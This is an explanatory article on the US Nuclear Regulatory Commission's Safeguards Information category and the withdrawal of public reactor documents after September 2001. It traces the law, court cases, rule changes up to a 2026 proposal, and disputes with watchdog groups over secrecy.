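# Nuclear Safeguards Information and the removal of public documents after 11 September 2001

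## How the public could watch over reactors before September 2001

Safeguards Information is a legal category that the US Congress created in 1980 to keep secret unclassified details of the measures that protect nuclear plants and materials from theft and attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors and fuel plants, administers it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC and other agencies removed thousands of documents from public access so that terrorists could not use them. Some of that secrecy was based on the 1980 law, but much more of it was based on looser labels for unclassified material. People who had used the documents to check on reactor safety protested.

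### The agency and its files

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. According to the NRC's own history, even supporters of nuclear power wanted separate agencies for the two jobs by then. The NRC had five commissioners and was responsible only for regulation. In its *Citizen's Guide* of December 1998, a handbook to its files, the NRC counted 104 commercial reactors in 31 states, which made about 22 per cent of the country's electricity.

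A company that wants to build or run a reactor must apply to the NRC for a licence. The application includes a safety analysis report, which describes the plant's design and analyses the accidents the plant must withstand. Once licensed, the company (now called a licensee) must apply to the agency for every amendment, renewal and exemption from the rules. It also files reports on equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns. The NRC gives each facility a docket number, which starts with 50 for reactors, and files the papers that pass between the company and the agency under that number, so a reader could follow one plant for decades.

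The agency released most of this without being asked. By 1998 it had released over two million documents to its Public Document Room in Washington, where librarians helped visitors find what they needed. It also paid for 86 local rooms in public, college and state libraries, 72 of them near power reactors. Most of the local rooms held the agency's public releases from 1981 onward on microfiche, including inspection reports, emergency plans, hearing transcripts and licensees' reports of what had gone wrong. According to Barnum and Yeates (1999), in *Incorporating the NRC Legacy Collection into the FDLP*, the local rooms were meant to let people who lived or worked near a plant see the records the NRC used to regulate it.

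In late 1999 the NRC stopped funding the local rooms and replaced them with an online library, the Agencywide Documents Access and Management System (ADAMS), which holds the full text of documents the agency has made public since 1 November 1999. Only ten comments came in on the change, and the NRC's *Electronic Availability of NRC Public Records* (1999) reproduces them with replies. The industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, liked the savings, and the state of Illinois expected better access. Gerry Slagis, of Pleasant Hill, California, applauded ADAMS but pointed out that people need to leaf through an old document before they decide which pages to order. The NRC answered that most of the libraries would keep their microfiche. But it did not plan to load the older papers into ADAMS routinely, and all 104 reactors were licensed before November 1999, so most of the original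 design papers stayed on film and paper.

ADAMS made it easier for a reader in Oregon to follow a plant in Ohio, but it also put the new files on one computer system that the agency controlled. Recalling microfiche from dozens of libraries would take months, whereas the NRC shut its whole website in one day, on 11 October 2001 (NRC, 2002).

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) let anyone request records that the NRC had not released, and the agency had to provide them unless one of nine exemptions applied. The exemptions cover classified material, trade secrets, personal privacy and some investigation files, among other things. The NRC promised access within 20 working days but did not always meet that limit. According to the agency's log, *Closed Appeal & FOIA/PA Cases by Subject* (1999), a request about planned sampling at a company named Advance Medical Systems took from 16 July to 10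 August 1999, within the limit. A request for the file on one safety allegation took from April to November 1998.

People requesting documents also had to rely on the agency's account of what it had. In 1985 a Californian asked for several old accident studies, and the NRC (1985) replied that one of them, a 1964 update of the first official estimate of what a large reactor accident could do, "was never completed". Brookhaven National Laboratory had done the calculations for the update, and the results were worse than those from 1957 because reactors had grown, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Von Hippel and Schoeppner, however, write in *Reducing the Danger from Fires in Spent Fuel Pools* (2016) that the Atomic Energy Commission finished the update in 1964 and that the public got it ten years later.

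### What outsiders did with the files

*Public Involvement in the Nuclear Regulatory Process* (2000), an NRC booklet, described how ordinary citizens could take part. Anyone could comment on a proposed rule, petition for a new one, or watch most technical meetings between the staff and a licensee. Under section 2.206 of the NRC's regulations, anyone could also petition the agency to take enforcement action against a particular plant, provided the petition gave specific facts. General opposition to nuclear power was not sufficient grounds. The agency's public files mattered so much partly because petitioners needed facts about pipes and welds that usually only the licensee had.

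Hearings gave outsiders more power than petitions did. A person directly affected by a reactor licensing decision could ask to become an intervenor, a party to the case alongside the company and usually the NRC's own staff. In a formal hearing, the parties had discovery, the right to demand relevant documents and answers from one another. Informal hearings, which the agency used for most fuel plants and materials licences, had no discovery, and the staff instead provided a file of relevant papers. According to a later NRC summary, the agency's General Counsel concluded in January 1999, more than two years before the attacks, that the law allowed informal hearings for nearly every type of case, though not for uranium enrichment plants.

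Engineers at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) helped to close the Yankee Rowe reactor in Massachusetts by reading government documents, including the owner's periodic reports to the NRC. UCS, a research and campaigning group, had worked on reactor safety since the early 1970s, and the owner was preparing to ask for a longer licence. Radiation makes steel brittle over the years, and a plant has no backup for a reactor vessel that breaks. According to EBSCO's *Yankee Rowe Nuclear Plant Is Shut Down*, the engineers concluded that the steel vessel around the core, especially a copper-bearing weld at its middle, had probably passed the point at which NRC rules required intensive study.

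On 4 June 1991 the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) and a regional group, the New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution, filed a 2.206 petition for the immediate shutdown of Yankee Rowe. Three weeks later the NRC refused, because its staff had found no undue risk. About a dozen nearby towns passed resolutions supporting the petition, and six members of Congress pressed for hearings, according to Swarthmore College's database of campaigns. In July the NRC (1991) was still assuring a resident of Shelburne Falls that the reactor vessel provided adequate protection. On 1 October the owner shut the plant down, a day before the commissioners had planned to meet on their staff's recommendation to close it "in view of uncertainties involving the reactor vessel" (NRC press release, *Yankee Rowe Shutting Plant; NRC Meeting Postponed*, 1991). The reactor never ran again, according to the UCS's *Yankee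 Rowe and Reactor Vessel Safety*.

The petition's influence on the staff's change of mind is hard to judge. But the uncertainty that finally persuaded the staff was close to what the petitioners had been arguing since June, and they could make that argument because the owner's reports were available to the public.

Other outsiders did much the same. After a steam generator tube failed at Indian Point 2 in New York in 2000, the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) and three other groups petitioned to stop the reactor from restarting with its old steam generators. When the owners of Vermont Yankee wanted to transfer its licence, the local Citizens Awareness Network contested the transfer and asked the NRC to wait until the state's Public Service Board had ruled. The network's expert was David Lochbaum, a UCS engineer who had spent more than 17 years in the industry.

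Lochbaum testified to the Senate in 2001, before the attacks, and listed eight reactor shutdowns since March 2000 that he blamed on ageing parts, including charred connector inserts, worn valve seals and a 25-year-old circuit breaker that started a fire. He took seven of the eight from the owners' own reports. He concluded that the plants' programmes for managing ageing were failing and that the NRC should not extend licences based on them. The list alone could not support that conclusion, because it left out the failures that maintenance had prevented. But the eight events were hard to dispute, and senators heard about them from someone outside the regulator and the industry.

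Public access was broad before 2001, but Lochbaum also complained that the files already had gaps. The NRC was letting owners test emergency equipment less often on the basis of risk studies for each plant, and the newest studies open to the public were nearly ten years old. UCS had compared the old studies and found that nearly identical plants got widely different results, but it could not check the ones the NRC was relying on.

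### Safety and security

Most of what the public read concerned safety, which is protection against accidents and natural hazards. Outsiders saw much less of security, which is protection against theft, sabotage and attack. For instance, the NRC closed its meetings when they turned to safeguards information.

In the 1990s the agency tested guards with mock attacks, in which a team of intruders tried to simulate destroying enough safety equipment to stop the core from being cooled. By 1998 it had tested 57 of the 68 plants, and the intruders succeeded at 27 of them, according to Lyman (2026) in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. Lyman, who works for UCS and is not a neutral party, adds that the owners had strengthened their defences for the tests. The agency cancelled the programme that summer, but brought the tests back after dissenting staff leaked their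 objections to the press.

Nuclear safety and security both aim to prevent a large release of radioactive material. The worst contaminant of land is caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, Chernobyl released about 30 per cent of the caesium-137 in its core, and the Fukushima reactors released about 1 to 3 per cent. Spent fuel, which plants store in deep pools of water, is a second possible source. Owners have packed these pools with several times as much fuel as their designers intended. If the water drains away, the metal tubes around recently used fuel can overheat and catch fire.

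The NRC has modelled an extreme earthquake at one Pennsylvania plant. The National Academies' *Expedited Transfer of Spent Fuel from Pools to Dry Casks* (2016) reports that, with a densely packed spent fuel pool and no successful emergency response, the release would average 8.8 million curies of caesium-137 and displace 4.1 million people for the long term. Chernobyl released about 2 million curies, according to Kang. The NRC put the chance of the pool release at roughly one in eight million per year, excluding sabotage.

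### The ladder of secrecy

The NRC protects information at different levels, which it describes on its page *Information Security*. The highest level is classified information, which comes in two kinds. Officials classify National Security Information under a presidential order because its release would damage national security. Restricted Data is secret under the Atomic Energy Act because it would help someone design, make or use nuclear weapons. Reading either kind requires a security clearance and a need to know.

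Safeguards Information (SGI) is unclassified, but Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act authorises the NRC to protect it. People who hold it must handle it much like a document classified Confidential, the lowest level of classification.

The NRC also withholds a broad mix of unclassified papers that rank below SGI. It now calls them sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information, or SUNSI. They include personnel records, lawyers' advice, trade secrets and security-related information, meaning material outside SGI that an attacker might use. The *NRC Policy for Handling, Marking, and Protecting Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information* applies where one can reasonably foresee harm to the public interest, to someone's commercial interests or privacy, or to the running of federal programmes. This test covers far more than the tests for the two higher levels. The practice is older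 than the name, since the NRC has explained that its staff merged 23 existing types of such information into the present groups after September 2001. A marking such as "Official Use Only" keeps a paper from routine public release, but the agency can refuse a FOIA request for it only under one of the nine exemptions.

Everything else was public. Federally funded university research was generally supposed to be either classified or unrestricted, but controls on unclassified research multiplied after the attacks (Knezo 2006, *"Sensitive But Unclassified" Information and Other Controls*, a study for the Congressional Research Service).

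Any such ladder is hard to apply because safety papers and security papers describe the same equipment. Suppose a drawing shows where a plant keeps its two emergency diesel generators and how the cables run from them to the cooling pumps. A neighbour with an engineer's help can use it to check whether one fire or flood would disable both generators, but an attacker can use it to choose what to blow up. The mock attackers of the 1990s won by doing that sort of damage. In October 2004 news reports pointed out that ADAMS held floor plans of university nuclear laboratories, with the locations and types of the nuclear material inside. NRC spokesman David McIntyre told Nextgov, in *NRC library goes off-line*, that since the September 2001 attacks the agency had "grappled with a contradiction as it were" between its duty to regulate in the open and the need to keep useful information from terrorists.

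## Safeguards Information, a legal secrecy category with limits

Congress added Section 147, the legal basis for SGI, to the Atomic Energy Act on 30 June 1980, in the act that authorised the NRC's spending for that year. An older provision, which comes right before it in the U.S. Code, lets the commission restrict information only where some law gives it the power. Section 147 is one such law, and Congress attached conditions to it.

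### What Section 147 allows

The NRC may use Section 147 only for information that specifically identifies a licensee's or applicant's detailed arrangements. Congress listed three kinds:

- how a company guards and keeps account of special nuclear material, which means plutonium and enriched uranium;
- its security measures for source material (unenriched uranium and thorium) and byproduct material (radioactive substances that reactors make, such as the cobalt in some hospital machines);
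- its security measures for equipment vital to the safety of a nuclear facility, and the location of that equipment.

For nuclear and radioactive materials, the section applies only to quantities that the NRC has judged significant. For vital equipment, the NRC may protect even the location, which a safety engineer may need as much as a saboteur does. A commenter on the SGI rules in 2005 wanted locations left out of the definition. The NRC replied in *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2006) that Congress had included them.

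A detail on the list becomes SGI only if the NRC determines that disclosing it could reasonably be expected to have a "significant adverse effect" on public health and safety or on the common defence and security. The expected harm must come from a significant increase in the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage. (Diversion is the quiet removal of nuclear material, usually by an insider.) Embarrassment to a company or a slight gain to an attacker does not meet this test. Even when a detail meets it, the NRC must apply only the minimum restrictions needed.

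Congress passed a similar section for the Department of Energy's weapons programmes, but it also allows the Secretary of Energy, when judging how much a disclosure would raise the danger, to consider what the danger would be if the information had never been available. Section 147 has no such provision, so one could argue that the NRC cannot easily designate a document as SGI after libraries have held it for years, since releasing it again would hardly make an attack more likely.

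Several clauses let the courts and Congress check how the NRC uses this power. A person who is refused a document can challenge the NRC's determination in federal court under the same FOIA provision that covers other refusals, so a judge can read the document and the agency must justify withholding it. The NRC cannot use Section 147 to keep information from the responsible congressional committees. Each time it issues an SGI regulation or order, it must also send Congress a report that identifies the type of information, justifies the finding of danger, and explains, with alternatives, why the restrictions are the minimum needed.

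Congress originally also required quarterly reports on how the NRC had applied every SGI regulation and order. That duty lapsed on 15 May 2000, under a general law that ended many standing reports to Congress. After the attacks sixteen months later, the NRC began to widen SGI by order. It still had to send Congress a report on each new order, but it no longer had to report regularly on how it was using them.

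### Shipment routes and the first lawsuit

The one outright exception in section 147 is that the Atomic Energy Act does not let the NRC prohibit disclosure of the routes and quantities of shipments of spent reactor fuel, high-level waste, source material or byproduct material.

The memos in *Withholding of NRC Spent Fuel Route Information from Public Disclosure* (Chilk and Dircks, 1980) record a discussion inside the agency that the exception ended. Samuel Chilk was the commission's secretary, and William Dircks ran its office for nuclear materials. The staff had given the commissioners a paper with several options for handling spent fuel shipment routes, and recommended publishing maps that showed only the interstate highway stretches. On 3 July 1980, three days after the act became law, Chilk sent the paper back and told the staff to read the new legislation. Dircks replied that the law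 now required disclosure. By October the staff had drafted a booklet with maps of the approved routes and the quantities shipped. They planned to send it to state governors first, then to the public document room, the press and people who had asked for the information.

Neither man recorded why Congress added the exception. But another section of the same act required the NRC to ensure that governors got advance notice of nuclear waste crossing their states, so Congress was probably thinking of the communities along the route.

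Dircks read the exception narrowly. His staff would go on withholding the routes of particular shipments, along with schedules and security details, although Congress had not distinguished between an approved route and the route of one truck. The issue came up again in 2005, when a commenter complained that the NRC's draft rules allowed disclosure of routes only for spent fuel and no longer mentioned the other materials. The NRC moved its wording closer to the statute but kept schedules and itineraries secret, because they combine routes and quantities with the timing of a shipment. Under *Protection of Safeguards Information* in the Code of Federal Regulations, as in force in July 2026, schedules stop being SGI ten days after the last shipment in a series. A town can therefore learn which road the casks use, but can learn when they travel only after the series has ended.

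The first lawsuit over Section 147 came almost at once. The Virginia Sunshine Alliance and others sued in August 1980, after the NRC refused their FOIA requests for certain safeguards information between March and June. A district judge ruled for the agency, and the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld that ruling on 8 December 1981 in *Virginia Sunshine Alliance v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The three appeals judges adopted the lower court's reasons and discussed only one further point, which was that the NRC had never sent Congress a report justifying the refusals.

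The NRC admitted this. But it had issued the refusals before the duty to report began on 30 June 1980, so the judges saw no need to decide whether such refusals require a report. They noted that the agency had never before withheld anything under Section 147, and found that in those circumstances a missing report did not force it to release documents it was otherwise right to withhold. They assumed that the NRC would report in future cases, and expressed no opinion on who could sue over a missing report or what a court should do about one.

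The NRC has to justify its "minimum restrictions" in its report to Congress. After 1981 it was still unclear whether anyone outside Congress could make the agency write the report.

### Who may read SGI, and how they must keep it

The NRC's regulations implement the statute with a long list of what counts as SGI. The list includes a plant's security plan, alarm layout, patrol routes and lock combinations, the size and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack, and lists of vital equipment in security papers. It also includes the details of the design basis threat, the hypothetical attacking force that a plant's guards must be able to defeat. Drawings of the security system count only if they show features that are hard for the public to see, so a drawing of a fence visible from the road is not SGI.

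The list also covers engineering and safety analyses, but only those that reveal site-specific details and whose release would meet the Section 147 test. For people who study accidents, this is the most important item on the list, because the papers they want are often analyses of this kind.

Readers of Safeguards Information (SGI) must have a "need to know" the particular information, pass an FBI criminal history check, which involves fingerprints, and be found "trustworthy and reliable" in a background check. Intervenors in licensing hearings must meet the same requirements. According to the NRC, the background check covers at least criminal history, identity, employment, education and personal references. The person who grants access decides whether the results are good enough. Some commenters worried that a licensee could use such a loose standard to shut out critics of nuclear power.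 The agency answered that doing so would be inconsistent with its rules, and its staff promised guidance on what counts as an acceptable check.

Until 2005 the NRC could demand fingerprints only from people who got SGI through a power reactor's owner or an applicant for a reactor licence. The Energy Policy Act of that year extended this to everyone the agency regulates, and to companies that had told it they intended to apply for its approval. The NRC then exempted several groups from the fingerprint and background checks, including federal, state and local officials who plan security or respond to emergencies, members of Congress who request SGI for oversight, and certain foreign representatives. It reasoned that the checks would delay inspections and slow communication in an emergency. People in these groups can still see SGI only if they need it.

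The Code of Federal Regulations requires every page of an SGI document to be marked at the top and bottom. The first page must also carry the name of the official who decided that the document was SGI, the date of the decision and a warning about penalties. When no authorised person is attending the document, it must be in a locked security container with no label showing its contents. It must be sent in two sealed envelopes, the outer one giving no hint of the contents, but it can go by ordinary first-class mail. People may write and store SGI only on a stand-alone computer that no unauthorised person can reach through a network. They may shred it if the strips are no wider than a quarter of an inch and thoroughly mixed.

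Anyone who breaks the SGI rules, including a person who has never worked for a nuclear company, risks a civil fine, and a wilful violation is a felony that can bring a prison sentence. The duty to protect SGI continues after a person leaves the job that gave access to it. Officials face no matching penalty for marking a document as SGI when it ought to be public.

Security defects are the hardest part of the category. Publishing an uncorrected defect, such as a stretch of fence that the guards' cameras can't see, would help an attacker. Once the plant's owner has fixed it, the public has a good reason to know that it existed and how long it lasted, and the NRC's older rule implied that the agency would release such findings. In 2005 the NRC proposed to make corrected weaknesses SGI as well, but it restored part of the old provision after a commenter objected. Corrected defects can now be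 released, but only after an assessment of factors such as trends across inspections and the effect on other plants with similar systems.

The worry about other plants is legitimate, since the same cameras may have the same blind spot elsewhere. But the rule sets no deadline for the agency to make that assessment or for the other plants to fix their fences, so a corrected defect can stay secret for a long time without anyone breaking the rule.

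SGI status also has no fixed duration. The NRC must remove a document from the category when it no longer meets the criteria, and whoever removes it must take care that it does not reveal SGI when combined with other, unprotected information. In 2006 the agency proposed that holders review SGI documents every ten years, but older ones only when they were in use or taken out of storage. The rule in force in 2026 does not require such a review, so a document can remain SGI because nobody has looked at it again.

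### How the category grew after 2001

Section 147 lets the NRC issue regulations after public comment or issue orders without it. After the attacks the agency used orders, which it sent to power reactors, fuel plants and companies that handled uranium or radioactive sources. Some of these recipients had never had to deal with SGI before. A November 2003 order covered firms that make or distribute items containing radioactive material, and anyone who obtained the SGI it described.

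In February 2005 the NRC proposed writing the orders into its regulations. Its *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2005) explained that orders bind only the licensees they name, so they would not cover companies that applied for licences later, and that the commission's policy was not to rely on orders indefinitely for general requirements. The proposal also gave the public its first opportunity to comment on the expansion as a whole, more than three years after it began.

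The proposal went further than the orders in places. The agency wanted SGI to include corrected weaknesses, detailed emergency planning scenarios and procedures, and information about worker screening. It also kept a tier that some of the orders had introduced, Safeguards Information–Modified Handling (SGI-M), for the security arrangements of smaller quantities of material and of research reactors. Access to SGI-M is limited to the same kinds of people as other SGI, but a locked file drawer is enough to store it.

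The NRC described the risk from disclosing SGI-M, the new tier, as "relatively low", although Section 147 covers only information whose release could have a significant adverse effect. One commenter thought that lower risk should mean more public access, and another suggested marking the material "Official Use Only" instead. The agency replied that SGI-M is SGI and meets the statutory definition, and that only the handling differs. A relatively low risk can still meet that definition, because a stolen hospital source could do real harm, though far less than a sabotaged reactor. But the NRC asserted that the category as a whole met the definition without showing that particular kinds of document did.

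The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received 25 separate letters on the proposal, along with 622 nearly identical ones from members of the public. Eleven of the 25 came from utilities and industry groups. The consumer group Public Citizen (2005) asked the agency to withdraw the proposal, which it said would "unduly and perhaps illegally" widen the Safeguards Information category. OMB Watch, which followed federal rules and public access to government information, called the amendments "extremely vague".

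The most specific objections came from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that had investigated security at nuclear plants since the mid-1990s. POGO accepted some secrecy, and shortly after the attacks it had urged the Department of Energy to take down detailed maps of nuclear weapons sites, which showed guard posts and hidden vaults. It objected that a person who held a document labeled SGI could not appeal the label within the agency.

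In September 2003, POGO wrote to the NRC's chairman, Nils Diaz, to question how the agency tested the defences of the Indian Point plant, and made the letter public. The NRC asked the group to stop distributing the letter, saying it contained SGI. By POGO's account, the agency at first refused to identify the offending passages and warned of civil and criminal penalties if the group continued. After POGO hired lawyers and threatened to sue, the NRC marked the passages, and senior officials dropped some of its SGI claims. POGO was then able to resume its criticism, leaving out the passages the NRC still considered SGI.

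This account comes from POGO, one party to the dispute, though POGO also thanked the agency for its willingness to talk. If the account is accurate, a small organisation could not tell for some time which of its own sentences were illegal to publish.

The NRC replied to all these comments in October 2006, when it published a revised proposal. It refused to add an appeal procedure like the one in FOIA, arguing that Section 147 does not require one and that it would be cumbersome and costly. It said the public could instead challenge the categories of information by commenting on the rule. But such comments don't help someone who thinks an official has mislabeled a particular letter, as POGO did. That person's remaining remedy is a lawsuit. The agency did eventually review POGO's letter passage by passage, so it was evidently able to review single documents, at least when the holder had lawyers.

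The NRC made substantial changes to the wording in response to objections. The first draft would have protected safety analyses and emergency planning procedures "related to" the physical protection of a plant. Public-interest groups said that neighbours would lose information they needed in an accident. The industry also objected, because it would have had to vet local emergency planners before working with them. The agency replaced "related to" with "revealing site specific details of", and "emergency planning" with "security-related". It also dropped information about workers' access to plants, after a complaint that secrecy there could discourage workers from raising safety concerns. The NRC still warned that parts of an emergency plan might be SGI, such as police response times or the size and tactics of the first teams to arrive.

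The NRC kept a clause that lets it add information to the category by order or regulation. Commenters feared the agency would use the clause arbitrarily, and one proposed allowing such orders only in emergencies. The NRC answered that Congress had not limited its orders to emergencies, and it promised only that any addition would stay within Section 147.

The two drafts also show how little the "minimum restrictions" clause constrained the agency in practice. In 2005 the NRC called its requirements the minimum necessary in the current threat environment. In 2006 it said the same of requirements that protected noticeably less information about emergency planning and worker screening. Unless the threat had eased, which the agency did not suggest, the first set cannot have been the minimum. The agency narrowed the rule because of the volume and detail of the comments, but it had issued the orders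 without receiving any.

OMB Watch's *Nuclear Commission Re-proposes Secrecy Rule* (2006) called the changes slight improvements but criticized the agency for rejecting most of the larger objections and adding few checks against overuse. The group expected the public-interest community to push again, but it seems not to have done so, at least in writing. The revised proposal drew only ten letters, which by the agency's count came from industry (six), states that regulate nuclear materials themselves (two), a university and one individual. The Nuclear Energy Institute opened its letter by agreeing that security information must be protected (Walters 2007, *Comments on the Proposed Rule, Protection of Safeguards Information*).

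The NRC published the final rule, *Protection of Safeguards Information*, on 24 October 2008, and it took effect on 23 February 2009. Its preamble still lists "emergency planning scenarios" among the additions, but the regulation itself, which is what binds licensees, uses the narrower phrase "security-related procedures or scenarios".

In the final rule, the NRC responded to a commenter who wanted some licences treated as SGI because they list the types and amounts of radioactive material that a company may hold. The NRC replied that such limits generally do not meet the definition, but that it could withhold the information anyway if disclosure raised security concerns. The conditions in Section 147 therefore limit what the NRC can call SGI, but a document that does not meet them does not automatically become public. It may go into the looser group of security-related information, where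 the agency's test after 2001 was whether a paper could be useful to an adversary.

### The proposal of June 2026

In June 2026 the NRC proposed treating SGI less like classified material. The NRC (2026) now considers its handling rules "very restrictive" and a poor fit for unclassified information and for the attackers it expects plants to face, who are not foreign states.

The change would make daily work with SGI easier. People could discuss SGI over commercial voice systems that use federally approved encryption, without first asking the NRC to approve the system. Draft guidance tells users to take precautions such as switching off recording and automatic transcription. Licensees could also let authorised staff view SGI on networked computers, if the documents stay on a protected central system and the user's machine only displays them. The NRC argues that stand-alone computers are a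 particular burden for companies designing new reactors, which need to consult SGI constantly because they are supposed to plan security into the design from the start.

Neither change would alter what counts as SGI or who may read it. The changes would make SGI easier to use for people who already have access, but would not help outsiders learn about a corrected defect. SGI could also appear on more screens, and the case for the change depends on how well licensees run the required security controls.

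The SGI provisions are a small part of a package that also covers drug testing, guard drills and spent fuel storage. The package follows Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, in which President Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its regulations wholesale and cut unnecessary burdens from its security rules. The commission's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, said the existing rules had for too long reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The public comment period closed on 27 July.

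The final security rule has been delayed. In February, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) listed it for 23 November 2026. By May, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks the rules issued under the order, listed it for 11 January 2027. It was still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) reported that the NRC had completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the order, a rule on a different subject. SGI stays on stand-alone computers until the agency finishes the security rule.

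## Withholding what might be useful to an adversary

Section 147 covers details of guards, alarms and vital equipment. Most of the papers that the NRC pulled from public view after September 2001 dealt with other things, such as evacuation, floods and the layout of buildings. According to the NRC (2004), it had never permitted classified or safeguards material on its website. The agency therefore needed a separate test for the rest of its public files, which its staff and commissioners worked out in memos between October 2001 and November 2004. This test is much easier to meet than the one Congress wrote in 1980.

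### The website shutdown of October 2001

In the weeks after the attacks, technical staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) picked out individual documents, and the agency removed them from its website, the public side of ADAMS and the headquarters reading room. Then it shut the whole website. The NRC (2004) dated the shutdown to 10 October 2001 in a letter from its chairman, Nils Diaz, to Representative Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, but NRC officials who briefed librarians in April 2002 gave the date as 11 October. Visitors found only a notice that the agency was reviewing everything on the site. According to Nextgov's *NRC shuts down Web site* (2001), Public Citizen called the shutdown an "overreaction", although Tyson Slocum, its research director for energy, agreed that agencies should review the sensitive information they post.

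The site came back on 17 October with very little on it. Calls and emails to the public document room doubled, and some callers worked for the plants' owners. In the reading room, staff now reviewed requests to the librarians and monitored access to the collections.

ADAMS stayed open, and for a time it held papers that the agency no longer allowed on its website. In notes for an interview with Richard Meserve, then the chairman, staff wrote that everything removed from the website had also been removed from ADAMS. Wayne Davis, of the agency's information office, told colleagues on 30 October that this was wrong, because the agency had kept whole categories of documents off the rebuilt website but had removed far less from ADAMS. Mindy Landau (2001), who was coordinating the removals, replied in *ADAMS & PDR Question* that the answer could stand with some clarification, since the documents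 that staff had singled out before the shutdown had been removed from both places. According to Diaz's later account, the review continued into 2002 and the agency removed the other categories from ADAMS as well.

In all, the NRC reviewed thousands of documents, mostly about power reactors and certain fuel plants, and removed more than 1,000. That is a small number beside the 2.5 million or so that it had released over 25 years, but it included whole classes of paper. Diaz listed for Markey the kinds that had not returned by December 2004:

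- emergency plans for reactors, and amendments to them;
- the risk notebooks for each plant, which help inspectors judge how serious a defect is;
- papers from a programme in which owners studied what external hazards, such as earthquakes and floods, could do to their plants;
- the NRC's standardised models for analysing accident risk;
- plant information books, data tables on spent fuel pools and various technical reports;
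- documents that gave the map coordinates of facilities;
- reports on the mock attacks of the 1990s;
- operators' procedures for abnormal conditions;
- papers on a pilot programme for assessing security and on proposed changes to the security rules.

Only the papers on the mock attacks and the pilot programme are about security in the ordinary sense. Most of the others describe how a plant might fail, or what people nearby should do if it does. Outsiders had used such papers to check on the regulator. Before 11 September, the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) had already complained that it could not see the plants' newest risk studies. Then the public lost access to the inspectors' notebooks and the hazard studies too.

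The withdrawals also affected hearings already under way. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group, asked the NRC to suspend a case about renewing the licences of the McGuire and Catawba plants in the Carolinas until their safety analysis reports were public again. The motion failed on 11 December 2001, according to the list of records in the NRC's *FOIA/PA-2002-0256* (2003). The reports eventually returned to the public files.

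### The first criteria

On 29 October 2001 William Travers, the NRC's executive director for operations, sent the commissioners a draft announcement for all staff. The agency filed it as COMSECY-01-0030, COMSECY being its label for a kind of memo on which commissioners vote. Travers (2001), in *Guidance to the Staff on Release of Information to the Public*, told the staff to consider withholding any document that contained one of these things:

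- a collection of facts about one plant that someone might use to exploit its features, with safety analysis reports and emergency plans among the examples;
- the specific location of a site, for which the website should give only the city and state;
- a physical weakness, or a potential one, that could be useful to terrorists;
- construction details, such as the thickness of a wall;
- anything that could be useful for breaching any barrier at a nuclear facility;
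- the quantity of radioactive material that a company had, or that its licence allowed.

Staff were to treat whatever they withheld as "Official Use Only" and to look for alternatives to public meetings at the plants. Travers marked the draft as not for public disclosure, but the agency released it the following April in response to a FOIA request, according to NRC's *FOIA/PA-2002-0183* (2002).

Travers rightly called the approach conservative, since nearly any engineering paper contains something that might help an attacker, and he did not ask the staff to consider what the public would lose. Jeffrey Merrifield, one of the five commissioners, objected to this when he voted on 17 November. He approved the idea of guidance, but in comments attached to his copy of Travers's memo (2001) he asked for a complete rewrite, warning that "improper, overly broad guidance" could seriously delay hearings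 and rulemakings.

Merrifield wanted the staff to check first whether each document held sensitive information, and then to consider what would follow from withholding it, including whether a law required its release. If neighbours or hearing parties needed the document, the staff should look for a way to give them most of it, by blacking out details, rewriting it, or showing it to the parties under a protective order. He asked, for example, whether emergency response would suffer if the public suddenly could not see emergency plans. He also warned against giving a document to one group of interested people and refusing it to another. But he suggested some tighter controls too, under which the staff would screen all incoming and outgoing documents and an office director would approve the release of anything sensitive.

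By January 2002 the commissioners were close to agreeing on a higher threshold, under which the NRC would withhold a paper only if it could give an attacker a "clear and significant benefit". Diaz, who was then an ordinary commissioner, tried to stop them. Diaz (2002), in *Staff Requirements*, gave five reasons in a memo to his colleagues on 22 January:

- The new phrase did not match the words "reasonable" and "adequate", on which the agency's other duties rest.
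- The threshold was so high that the agency could end up releasing information it ought to withhold.
- A test of what "can be reasonably expected" would let the staff's judgements shift with the threat while the standard itself stayed the same.
- New terms tend to spread from one area of regulation to others.
- The public would hold the commission accountable for meeting a "clear and significant" standard, which would be hard to defend.

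The flexibility that Diaz wanted is useful because the agency cannot rewrite its rules every time the intelligence changes. But if a standard can mean something different each year, outsiders have little to hold the agency to. Diaz nearly acknowledges this in his last reason, since the accountability he worried about is the purpose of a firm threshold.

Diaz lost the argument for the time being. On 25 January the commission told the staff to rewrite the criteria, and the result went to the commissioners on 4 April 2002 as COMSECY-02-0015. *Withholding Sensitive Homeland Security Information from the Public* (Travers, 2002) allowed the staff to withhold information only if it could provide a clear and significant benefit to an adversary in a potential attack. They should not withhold general or marginal information. They had to weigh the harms of secrecy against its benefits and release the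 document if the outcome was uncertain. They should also consider redacting or rewriting important documents so that most of the content could be released.

Travers had also redrafted the criteria. They no longer mentioned exact locations, the quantities of material or "potential" weaknesses. "Any barriers" had become "key barriers", and four of the five remaining criteria now contained the word "clear" or "clearly". The fifth covered the current status of equipment but exempted general facts, such as whether a reactor was at full power or shut down.

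In *Staff Review of Draft Response to Staff Requirements Memorandum*, Gordon (2002), a staff member, told a colleague in March that the new criteria on physical weaknesses and on breaching barriers covered material that was already Safeguards Information, and recommended deleting them. Both criteria stayed in, so an official could withhold a paper about a site's access controls under these looser criteria, without the finding of danger that Section 147 requires.

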